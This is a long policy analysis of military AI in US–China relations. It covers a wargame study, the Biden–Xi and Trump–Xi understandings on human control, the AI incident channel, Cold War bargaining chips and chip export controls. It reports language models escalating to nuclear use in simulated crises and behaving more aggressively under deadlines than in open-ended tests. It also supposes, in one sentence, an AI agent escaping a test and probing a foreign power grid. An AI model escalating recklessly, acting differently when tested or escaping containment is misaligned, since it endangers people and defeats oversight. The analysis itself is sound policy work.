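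Time pressure changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than the other models'. In games without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against another model. When it faced a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won three-quarters of its games against other models. Anyone who tested it only in open-ended games would have thought it cautious, but a real missile warning always comes with a deadline.

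Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish every finding with statistical confidence, that the scenarios cover a small sample of possible crises, and that newer models may behave differently. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the storyline. The rules also rewarded escalation, because the side that took the more aggressive action each turn generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. The models may therefore have escalated because it helped them win.

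Nobody ran the same games with human players, so the 95 percent figure cannot show that the models were more reckless than people would have been under these rules. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models behaved more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Together, the two results make it more likely that this tendency is real, although neither measures how strong it would be in a real crisis.

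The models in Payne's games made the decision that Biden and Xi reserved for humans, and Payne notes that nobody proposes to let language models make it. The finding about concessions is more relevant to advice from AI, which the statement does not address. If staff asked a model for options and it listed only ways to apply pressure, a hurried president might not notice that it had left out ways to back down. But Payne did not test the models as advisers, and a model that plays to win may answer quite differently when an officer asks it for a balanced list. The study is a reason to test models in that role before anyone relies on them.

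### The American rule and its rescission

The clearest domestic version of the rule was in the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which Biden had called for in NSM-25. The framework prohibited agencies from using AI to take a human out of the loop for "actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* explained that agencies could not get a waiver from this or any of the framework's other prohibitions.

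Even this rule prohibited only using AI "with the intent or purpose" of removing the human. It would not have covered a warning officer who stayed in the loop but approved every model output, as long as nobody had intended to remove human judgment. Other parts of the framework addressed this problem better. When AI output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant national security risks, agencies had to test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and guard against overreliance. These requirements would probably have applied to a model used to assess missile warnings. The framework also made the Political Declaration, a foreign policy pledge, a domestic requirement by instructing agencies to follow it in their military use of AI.

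In June 2026, Trump issued NSPM-11, which rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance." That phrase covers the framework, since Biden had ordered it in NSM-25. The published text of NSPM-11 has no clause on nuclear weapons. NSPM-11's classified annex and a new policy for governing AI in national security systems were both due by September 3, and either could restate, change or omit the nuclear rule. It is not publicly known whether the annex was issued on time or what it says about nuclear weapons.

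The rescission does not establish that American launch policy changed. In 2022, two years before the framework existed, the United States had already promised to keep humans in control, so the policy did not depend on the framework. The Trump administration also said in May 2026, weeks before the rescission, that a human would stay in the loop for decisions to use nuclear weapons. No official is known to have withdrawn either promise. An internal Pentagon or Strategic Command rule may also require this, but the most sensitive rules about nuclear command would normally be classified.

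Until June 2026, an American diplomat could show a foreign counterpart a published order that told agencies exactly what they must not do with AI in this field. Now the diplomat can point to the earlier promise and the later assurance, but the order is gone and any replacement may be secret. This is the closest link in the nuclear field between faster adoption and weaker restraint, because Trump sped up adoption and removed the order in the same memorandum. Faster adoption did not require this, since he could have opened the armed forces to the newest models and kept a single sentence about nuclear weapons.

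### What Congress has written into law

Trump's memorandum could not repeal a law Congress had passed in December 2024, a month after the meeting in Lima. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the law's nuclear provision to the position Biden and Xi had just taken. According to AGORA's database copy of the law, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by ..." on nuclear weapons, or the checking of orders from command authorities.

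This wording covers roughly the steps that follow the decision addressed in the Biden–Xi statement. It assumes that the president makes the decision and requires human action to carry it out. For the steps before the decision, Congress encouraged careful use of AI. It saw opportunities to strengthen early warning networks and make planning more efficient, but warned against any increase in the risk that someone could compromise the country's most critical weapons. Section 1638 is also a statement of policy with no penalty or reporting requirement, so it would be difficult to enforce against a president who interpreted it loosely.

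The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a stricter rule in its defense bill for fiscal year 2027, which would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon," according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee finished its draft on June 10, five days after Trump issued NSPM-11, but members of both parties had already sought such a ban in 2023. The committee's Republican majority accepted the 2026 language, most of which came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

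If Congress passed this clause, the central part of the Lima statement would become a duty under US law that a president could not remove by memorandum. The clause would still allow a model to summarize the warning, recommend a strike and choose the targets, as long as a person decided whether to launch. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee did not include the ban. Her bill also classifies any use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications as "high-consequence" (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). That category covers the analysis and advice that the Lima statement leaves out.

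The committee approved the whole defense bill by 18 votes to 9, with Gillibrand voting against it. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026), the committee also asked the Pentagon, in an accompanying instruction, for a briefing on its efforts to reduce nuclear risks with Russia and China. Congress could use the briefing to ask what has happened to the principle Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima.

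The launch clause could still change or be dropped. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate had only a committee text. The two chambers must agree on one text before it can go to the president, and no agreed version is known to be public.

The American texts and the Lima statement protect different parts of the path from warning to launch:

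| Text | Informing the decision | Making the decision | Carrying it out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French promise, 2022 | Human control and involvement | Implied | Human control and involvement | Political pledge |
| Framework under NSM-25, October 2024 | Human in the loop | Implied; names the president | Human in the loop | Rescinded in June 2026 |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Not covered | Human control | Unclear | Political statement |
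| Section 1638, December 2024 | Encourages careful use of AI | Assumes the president decides | Positive human actions | Law, as a statement of policy |
| Senate committee's bill, June 2026 | Not covered | No use of AI | Unclear | No agreed final text |

With the framework gone, the 2022 promise is the only one of these texts still in effect that requires human control over the information a president would act on. China has never joined it. The United States also voted in 2025 against a United Nations resolution that demanded human control over nuclear command systems as a whole. A frontier model would be most useful to the armed forces for the analysis and advice that come before a launch decision, and the United States and China have no published agreement about either.

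## The Trump–Xi talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. By then US forces had given most of their staff access to commercial models and had reportedly used Claude in operations against Iran. These talks are therefore better evidence than the Biden–Xi statement of whether using commercial AI in the US military makes China unwilling to discuss limits on military AI.

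### Beijing, May 13–15

The Geneva talks of May 2024 never had a second round. In Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to restart government-to-government talks, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed this on May 19, but neither government published a full agenda. On his way home, Trump said he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails," which is well short of an agreement on guardrails.

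Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to ensure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models." As Fudan University points out, this moved the subject away from military competition between the two countries. A protocol against terrorists and criminals would not require anything of either country's armed forces.

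Even that protocol was still only a proposal. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of expert comments, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society called it a discussion worth watching. Lee thought Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model had given the subject some urgency. Chinese officials first treated the model's abilities as American hype, then began to worry that such systems could expose Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure to attack. If Lee is right, a commercial model helped bring China to the talks because of its hacking ability, not because US forces adopted it.

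American and Chinese descriptions of the summit also differed on other subjects. *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Trump said he had raised "denuclearization" and received a very positive response, while Foreign Minister Wang Yi's statement did not mention nuclear arms control. The White House also announced shared positions on Iran and North Korea that Chinese statements did not affirm. Both governments used the phrase "strategic stability," but *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) concludes that they meant different things by it. These differences are a reason for caution about any agreement that only American officials have described.

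### Washington, September 24–25

Shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York. Lonergan reports that American officials proposed a dialogue through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. For example, if an AI agent at an American company escaped from a test and began probing the control systems of a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the US government. A quick message from Washington could stop them from retaliating.

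Trump wanted no new limits on AI. On the day of the summit, he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is," and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi did not seem to agree. At the White House, he said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to ensure that AI development "is always under human control," according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). But he was talking about AI in general and did not mention weapons in that remark.

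The summit produced two modest agreements. According to the American fact sheet, which Lonergan quotes, the governments would hold a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue," with the next exchange by November, and form "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents." Super intelligence is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. According to the Chinese account, the two countries could continue their dialogue, and AI "must be kept under human control."

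The two governments did not fully agree on what to call the subject. The White House said both sides would use Trump's label, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China respected the American wording. The difference is trivial in itself, but once again the White House announced an agreement and Beijing described something looser.

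Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together." The September agreements are consistent with her view.

### Shenzhen, November 19

In a speech on November 10, before the third meeting, Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology," according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

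Trump and Xi met during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, three days after Washington announced tighter chip restrictions. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC afterward that they had agreed on the value of "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, he said he opposed strong AI regulation and would not allow it.

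Bessent gave a much more specific account on CNBC the next day. Lawder and Chiacu report that he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions." Later in the interview he put it differently, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." He counted the agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip and said competition over AI would not affect it.

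The Chinese account does not include this agreement. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control." Xinhua presented this as Xi's own appeal, not as an agreement between the presidents, and did not mention military decisions. The only new agreement it reported was to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

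No joint text is known to exist. In *ICYMI* (2026), the White House promoted a Fox News interview that Trump gave from Shenzhen. It does not appear to have published a fact sheet on the meeting, although it published one after the September summit. Beijing does not appear to have confirmed or denied what Bessent said. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

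Bessent's account is still plausible. Xi called for human control of AI in both September and November, and China's delegation at A Coruña had said weapons should remain under human control. But Beijing has shown it will publish a commitment when it wants one on record, as it did with the sentence on nuclear weapons in 2024. Without a Chinese statement, outsiders cannot tell whether Xi agreed with a general remark that Bessent later made more precise, or agreed to the whole idea but preferred not to commit the Chinese military in public.

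It is also unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as upcoming, and neither government appears to have announced a session since. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the administration may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. If so, the administration has not yet published any of the testing practices Bessent expected the two sides to share.

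### How the understanding compares with the 2024 statement

| | Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Shenzhen understanding, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | The use of nuclear weapons | "Major" military actions, or any military decision that AI makes |
| What humans must do | Keep control of the decision | Be "involved"; AI may not be "autonomous" |
| Published source | Readouts from both governments | A television interview with Bessent |
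| Chinese confirmation | Yes, in nearly the same words | None known |
| Definitions | None | None |
| Verification | None | None known |

The Shenzhen understanding deals directly with AI and extends well beyond nuclear weapons, but how far depends on the meaning of "major." An air campaign against another country would surely count as major, and a drone strike on one truck probably would not. Shooting down a single patrol aircraft over the South China Sea would take few weapons but could start a war between the United States and China. Bessent's phrase "any military decisions" would cover all three cases, while his other two phrasings might cover only the first. He was speaking off the cuff, so his wording may not reflect a choice the presidents made.

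The understanding's weaker point is its authority, since Bessent runs the Treasury and does not command troops. Neither Trump nor Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is known to have ordered American commanders to follow it, and no order to the Chinese military is known either. If the United States accused China of breaking the Shenzhen understanding, China could reply that it had never made such a promise. An accusation about the Lima statement would be easier to support, because the United States could quote Beijing's own readout.

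For now, the 2024 statement is the better commitment within its narrow field. The Shenzhen understanding could become more important, but only if both governments put it in writing.

### A strike approved in eight seconds

Suppose US forces want to disable the air defenses around a port. A frontier model analyzes the intelligence overnight but misses a report that families are sheltering in a building next to one of the radars. It proposes firing twelve missiles at four radar sites, with a launch time for each missile and an estimate of civilian deaths. The officer with authority over the strike opens a one-page summary, sees that the model rated its confidence "high," and approves the plan eight seconds later.

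This strike would probably comply with the understanding as Bessent described it, because a human was involved before the launch and the AI did not act on its own. He did not say how long the officer must spend on the decision or what the officer must know.

The strike would fail a stricter standard of human control, which requires a person to have enough information to decide as well as the authority. The officer could have stopped the strike but had no time to find a reason to. Xi's phrase "under human control" might require this standard, but he did not define the phrase, and a government defending the strike could say that the officer was in control throughout.

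Eight seconds can be enough if the officer spent the previous afternoon reviewing each site with analysts and a lawyer, because the final approval might then only confirm that nothing had changed. A useful rule would therefore specify what the officer has to check, such as recent images of each site and the evidence behind the casualty estimate, rather than a minimum time.

Bessent's formulations differ when applied to a longer operation. The officer might approve the opening strike and then let AI-controlled weapons find and attack new targets around the port for two days. A human would have been involved in launching the operation, as one version requires. But the weapons would then choose and attack targets without further approval, which seems to be what Bessent meant by "autonomous." Negotiators would have to decide which version they wanted. They may not have long, because the Pentagon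 reportedly anticipates, in its revised targeting doctrine, systems in which AI initiates an action under human control.

On the looser reading, American forces would have to change very little. The US military already says that humans make the final decisions when it uses AI in the conflict with Iran. Even a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon approved under Directive 3000.09 is involved in the decision to deploy it. Trump could therefore accept the understanding without slowing the adoption of frontier models he ordered in June.

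The talks count against the claim that fast adoption makes China refuse to discuss military AI. In March, China's defense ministry condemned the American military's use of AI, yet by Bessent's account Xi accepted a verbal commitment in November that was broader than the one he had made to Biden. But a commitment this loose is compatible with almost any military use of a frontier model, so it doesn't show that integration leaves American diplomacy unharmed. A harder test would be a proposal that required the Pentagon to give up a particular use, or to delay one until officers had time to check the model's work. Neither government is known to have made such a proposal at any of the three meetings.

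### Lonergan's case for confidence-building measures

Writing after the September summit and before Shenzhen, Lonergan argued for judging the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, not as arms control. She believes both governments recognize a tradeoff. Each wants the military advantages of AI, from faster intelligence analysis to target recommendations, and each sees the other as its main rival. But both worry about how AI could affect decisions about nuclear weapons, even if neither lets a machine launch one. A confidence-building measure suits both governments because they can accept it without giving up any of those advantages. Lonergan also notes that China's leaders regard AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule, so the two sides may have different dangers in mind when they discuss AI risks.

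She draws on measures that the United States and the Soviet Union adopted during the Cold War, but cautions that today's rivalry and the nature of AI both raise new problems. An article in Lawfare suggests the 1963 Hotline Agreement and the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement as models for an AI hotline. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) points to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as an earlier success in avoiding miscalculation.

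The 1963 agreement created a direct line between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The 1971 agreement specified when the two governments should contact each other, for example after an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. The 1972 agreement set rules for ships and aircraft operating near one another, including a ban on simulated attacks against the other side's ships. None of the three reduced the number of weapons either country had.

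The arrangement Trump and Xi agreed on in September most resembles the 1963 line, but it still lacks the kind of instructions the two superpowers added in 1971. According to EconoTimes, Bessent has said that either country should be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its models, but public statements do not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The presidents have not announced anything like the 1972 rules. An AI equivalent might require both navies to keep autonomous drones a certain distance from each other's ships.

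AI incidents are also harder to recognize than the nuclear accidents that worried officials in 1971. A navy's planning model might misidentify a fishing fleet as a landing force and recommend moving warships toward it, and officers might not discover the error for days. Even then, reporting it would reveal to a rival how the navy uses AI and where its model fails. Governments would need to agree in advance on which incidents are serious enough to report, or each would be tempted to report only what the other had already noticed.

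The choice of negotiators may also limit the talks. Bessent and He are economic officials, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the September exchanges on AI took place during trade consultations. Their channel may work well if a runaway commercial model attacks a bank, but they would need the two militaries to take part in handling an accident involving armed drones, and neither government has said that they will.

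China's record with similar channels is a further reason for doubt. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) sets out to explain why Beijing ignores Washington's crisis hotline. The title hints that Beijing may think a reliable hotline would encourage American forces to take more risks near China's coast, as a seatbelt may encourage a driver to speed. Beijing has also broken off talks over unrelated disputes. According to Davenport, it cited American arms sales to Taiwan when it discontinued talks on reducing nuclear risks in July 2024. A channel that depends on good relations could fail in a crisis over Taiwan, when both governments would need it most.

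If the channel works, the spread of frontier models through both militaries makes it more valuable, because more headquarters will rely on systems that can fail in unfamiliar ways. Integration could increase the need for confidence-building measures while making binding limits harder to negotiate. The two governments could begin with steps that leave every model in service, such as naming the offices responsible, agreeing on a few examples of reportable incidents and exchanging test messages. They could include these steps, and a written version of the Shenzhen understanding, in the action plan they have agreed to draw up. Trump and Xi may have another chance to discuss it at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

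## Whether military AI gives Washington something to trade

### The lead-first argument

Bessent has argued throughout 2026 that American strength in AI makes diplomacy possible. In May he credited the American lead for "wholesome discussions" with China (*China Economy*, 2026). In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026).

His argument has some force. A country that is behind has good reasons to negotiate, because an agreement might stop the gap from growing and would teach it something about the systems it may one day face. The country in front can accept a limit that slows both sides equally, because it would keep its lead. Military use could add to the pressure to negotiate, since a model that helps American staffs plan a campaign in half the time might threaten a Chinese general in a way that one that writes software for banks does not.

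Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, agrees with part of this. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) writes that he worked hard to keep the American lead and that competition makes talks essential. But he wants talks because the danger is shared. He thinks that as both militaries use more AI and decide faster, a system becomes more likely to start or escalate a conflict by accident. He does not claim that the lead wins concessions, and his own experience suggests that it wins them slowly. The United States was also ahead in 2024, yet it needed more than a year of negotiation to get one sentence about nuclear weapons.

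### Being ahead and giving something up

Suppose one navy has much quieter submarines than its neighbor. The neighbor may be eager to talk about avoiding collisions, and it will probably accept a hotline, which requires it to give up almost nothing. If the stronger navy wants the neighbor to keep its submarines out of a certain strait, it will have to offer something in return, such as staying out too.

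The American lead in AI may work like the quieter submarines. The lead could explain why Beijing came to the talks in 2026 and accepted a dialogue and an incident channel, neither of which required Beijing to give up a capability. It does not show what Beijing would give up, or what Washington would have to offer in return.

The belief that the United States must keep its lead in AI can also make it harder for Washington to offer limits. Bessent said in September that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter," according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins," in a remark that Lonergan quotes. An official who believes this will see almost any limit as too great a concession. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recounts that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in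 September because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

A limit on one military use of AI need not slow the technology's development. If the Pentagon promised never to let a model choose targets among China's nuclear forces, the promise would not reduce American laboratories' lead. The lead-first argument is therefore compatible with narrow military limits, although its main advocates have not proposed any.

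### What makes a bargaining chip work

The idea of a bargaining chip became common during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which the United States and the Soviet Union began in 1969. *Equality + Bargaining Chips = Arms Race* (Hayes, 1974) used the term for developing, deploying or keeping forces in order to have something to offer in negotiations.

For a military capability to work as a bargaining chip, a rival must care enough about limiting it to offer something in return, and the holder must be willing to give it up. Each side needs some way to check that the other is keeping the bargain. Negotiators must also be able to deliver what they offer, which may mean overruling the commanders who use the capability.

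Hayes saw that these requirements conflict. A rival will not make concessions for a weapon that the holder plans to scrap anyway, so the holder has to fund the weapon, test it and publicly defend it as important. Over time the program attracts money, people build careers on it, and some come to sincerely believe in it. By the time the rival takes the weapon seriously, the holder's officials may refuse to trade it.

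A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how growing dependence changes a deal. Let *p* be the chance that the rival complies, *g* the holder's gain if it does, and *c* the cost of accepting the limit. The trade pays when

*p* × *g* > *c*

If the gain is 10 and the loss from accepting the limit is 4, the trade is worth making when *p* is above 0.4. Suppose negotiators wait two years while planning staffs come to depend on the models, and the loss rises to 8. Now *p* must be above 0.8, even though the rival is no less honest than before.

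This formula assumes that the holder loses all of *c* even if the rival cheats. With inspection, the holder can discover the cheating and drop the limit early. If it does so a quarter of the way through the agreement, it loses only a quarter of *c*. The trade is then worthwhile when *p* × (*g* − *c*) is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*/4.

| Cost of the limit | Chance of compliance needed if cheating goes unnoticed | Chance needed if the holder catches it early |
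|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Early detection offsets much, but not all, of the damage from dependence. The rival makes its own calculation, using its own estimate of whether the United States will comply, and a deal requires both sides to expect a gain. Nobody knows the real figures for military AI, so these calculations can only show which facts matter.

### What happened to four Cold War chips

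| Capability | Did Moscow want it limited? | Would the holder part with it? | Could the other side check? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American missile defense | Yes | Yes | Yes, by satellite | Limited in 1972 |
| Multiple warheads on one missile | Unclear | No | Only before testing | Kept |
| American long-range cruise missiles | Yes | Less each year | Poorly, except on aircraft | Mostly kept |
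| NATO's new missiles of 1979 | Yes | Yes, for Soviet missiles | Yes, by inspectors on site | Eliminated under the 1987 treaty |

#### Missile defense

The Nixon administration wanted its Safeguard antimissile system largely for leverage in arms talks with the Soviet Union, and this partly worked. According to Huisken's *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (1980), Soviet negotiators at first wanted to discuss only missile defenses, while the Americans insisted on limiting offensive weapons too. In 1972 the two countries signed both the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which confined each side's defenses to two sites, and an interim agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers.

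Hayes was unimpressed because the United States had given up a system that might not have worked and that Congress was unlikely to fund in full. The Soviet Union had stopped adding launchers when it apparently preferred to test better missiles. He saw the same pattern in the Washington Naval Conference of 1922, where the United States abandoned a shipbuilding program that Congress probably would not have paid for. These trades were possible because each side gave up so little. That is a weakness in them as arms reductions, but a limit on missile defense still had value because it removed one reason for the other side to build more missiles.

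#### Multiple warheads

In 1968 the United States began testing MIRVs, missiles that could each drop several nuclear warheads on separate targets. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) describes a struggle between State Department officials, who wanted to ban MIRVs, and the White House and the Pentagon, which did not. Gerard Smith, the head of the American arms control agency, warned in 1969 that leaving a weapon out of an agreement would only divert the arms race into it.

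The 1972 agreement did not limit MIRVs. Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, assured senators that the United States would keep its lead in warheads for the life of the agreement even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. His deputy put the American total at about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 for the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles.

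Hayes and Kieninger disagree about what went wrong. Hayes treats MIRVs as a bargaining chip, but one whose development gained too much momentum. He argues that once the Americans had tested them, Moscow would not accept a ban, because satellites could detect a test but not count the warheads inside a missile. Kieninger, who had access to the archives, shows that Nixon and Kissinger wanted the advantage for its own sake and hoped it would restore American superiority. His account has better evidence and makes the case more relevant to Bessent's argument, because Nixon's government also valued its lead too highly to trade it. That lead was shrinking within a few years. No one can know whether Moscow would have kept to a ban, but Washington had the most to offer before the Soviet program caught up.

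#### Cruise missiles

Defense Secretary Melvin Laird proposed a long-range nuclear cruise missile in June 1972, within weeks of the first SALT agreements. Huisken finds clear evidence that the Defense Department wanted it partly as a bargaining chip. The Soviet Union had refused to discuss its own naval cruise missiles, and American officials concluded that it would keep refusing until the United States had something comparable.

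By early 1975 the Soviet Union was deeply worried about the American cruise missile, as a bargaining chip is meant to make the other side. But the armed forces and the NATO allies had by then found more and more uses for the missile, so American negotiators had less and less to offer. In early 1976 Kissinger tentatively agreed to ban the Tomahawk cruise missile from submarines and to allow only ten cruisers to carry ten missiles each, according to the Naval Submarine League. He had sent the outline to the Pentagon for comment, but no such ban took effect.

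The SALT II treaty of 1979 put some limits on cruise missiles. It counted each bomber carrying long-range cruise missiles as if it were a missile with multiple warheads. A protocol restricted the range of deployed sea- and ground-launched versions to 600 kilometers, but only until the end of 1981. The United States planned to build about 3,400 of the air-launched type. Huisken found no sign that officials had thought much about what would happen once both sides had such weapons. In February 1979, officials revealed that the Soviet Union was testing its own.

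#### NATO's missiles in Europe

The best case for bargaining chips began in December 1979, when NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983, some of them cruise missiles, and offered at the same time to negotiate limits on such weapons. The Soviet Union was then replacing its old missiles aimed at Western Europe with the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads. Huisken reports that allied governments thought they could not win public support for the American missiles without the offer to negotiate.

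Moscow clearly cared about the new missiles. Two months before the decision, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev offered to reduce his medium-range forces if NATO deployed nothing new. NATO refused and went ahead. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks in 1983, when the first missiles arrived, and returned in 1985. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the two countries agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

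NATO had said from the start that its missiles were negotiable, and many Europeans were glad to see them go, so the momentum Hayes described had less time and support to build. The treaty also solved a problem that Huisken had considered very difficult. Nobody could tell from the outside whether a cruise missile carried a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so negotiators banned both kinds, and any missile that inspectors found would have been a violation.

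Supporters of the lead-first argument can fairly cite this treaty, since deployment came before agreement. But the agreement took eight years and a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to cut military spending. He may have mattered more than the missiles did. NATO also offered to give up the weapons it was deploying, and Washington has made no comparable offer about its military AI.

### Why a model is harder to trade than a missile

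Suppose the United States and China agreed not to use frontier models to rank targets among each other's nuclear missile bases. The United States could delete the model from its targeting system and announce that it had done so, but nobody could prove that no copy remained. A technician with a backup could restore the model the same afternoon, whereas replacing a destroyed Pershing missile would have required a factory and months of work.

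The United States could not offer to scrap the model, because banks, hospitals and software companies use it too. Sullivan points out that a fairly straightforward line separates nuclear power from nuclear weapons, whereas the same AI model can advance research and help deliver lethal force. Washington could offer only to stop one use of a product that remained on sale. Chinese and American officials would each know that the other country's military could resume that use within days.

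A secret use would also be hard to detect. Missiles and warheads have physical signatures, as Sullivan notes, but counting algorithms and assessing what each can do is a different kind of task. The model in this example would run on ordinary-looking servers inside a classified network. Satellites can find the large data centers where companies train models, but ranking a few hundred targets takes little computing power. An inspector who watched the system at work would see which targets the United States had chosen, so even a government that was keeping its promise would refuse the inspection.

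#### What governments could check

The cruise missile talks suggest a partial answer. Since satellite images could not show what a missile under a wing contained, the negotiators counted the aircraft and required that bombers carrying cruise missiles look different from those that did not. Governments could likewise limit the equipment a rival can see instead of the AI software inside it. They might agree to keep armed drones at least 50 kilometers from the home ports of each other's missile submarines, whether an AI model, a simpler program or a pilot controlled the drones. They could check most of this with radar.

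Such a rule would not cover decision-support systems. For those systems, the two sides could keep sealed records of each strike, showing what the model recommended, what other evidence the officer saw and how long the decision took. After a serious incident, they could open the relevant record to investigators both sides trusted. A government could forge its records, so this would discourage carelessness better than deception. It might still be worth having, because a careless strike is one of the likelier ways for AI to start a war that neither side wants.

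The experience with MIRVs also suggests agreeing on limits before a capability spreads. Once thousands of staff officers use models for targeting, no inspection could prove that they had stopped. A rule against a use that neither military has adopted would not require proof that either had given it up, although the first violation would still be hard to detect.

#### Who wants the limit and who could deliver it

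China's interest in a trade is uncertain. It gave up nothing when its defense ministry voiced criticism in March, and no Chinese official is known to have said what Beijing would give in return for a change. China's military wants the same technology, so Beijing might value its own freedom to use it more than limits on the United States.

It is also doubtful that Washington is willing to trade limits on military AI. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered faster adoption and did not set aside any use of AI as something to negotiate over. The Pentagon's refusal to write Anthropic's two bans into a contract could be read more generously, as a way to keep something to trade, though no official is known to have defended it on those grounds. A government that promises a supplier it will never build a certain weapon gives up something it might have traded to a rival.

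As commander in chief, Trump could order the armed forces to honor a limit, but Bessent, who has led most of the talks, could not. Kissinger's Tomahawk proposal is a warning, since he had far more influence over military policy than a Treasury secretary normally does. Sullivan adds that competing private companies drive AI development in the United States, so a government has to involve more people in negotiations over AI than it did in those over missiles. A narrow limit on military use would avoid some of this difficulty, because the Pentagon can stop using a model without its developer's permission.

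### No known offer

No American official is known to have offered to limit military use of frontier models in exchange for anything. Neither the Biden–Xi statement nor the Political Declaration proposed that the Pentagon stop any activity on the condition that China stop it too.

The 2026 talks were no more ambitious. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Bessent said shortly before the September summit that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. Neither side is publicly known to have made a concession in connection with the Shenzhen understanding. Governments do make offers in secret, and a failed offer might stay secret for years. But so far there is no known case by which to judge the claim that the United States could use military AI as a bargaining chip.

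### Chip export controls

Washington has been much more willing to bargain over the chips that AI runs on. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration stopped sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export limits, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In January 2026 the Commerce Department went further and agreed to consider licenses for the more powerful H200 case by case instead of presuming denial.

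By May 11 the department had approved 879,868 Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). That was about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The approvals included 272,000 chips for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. Few of the approved chips reached China.

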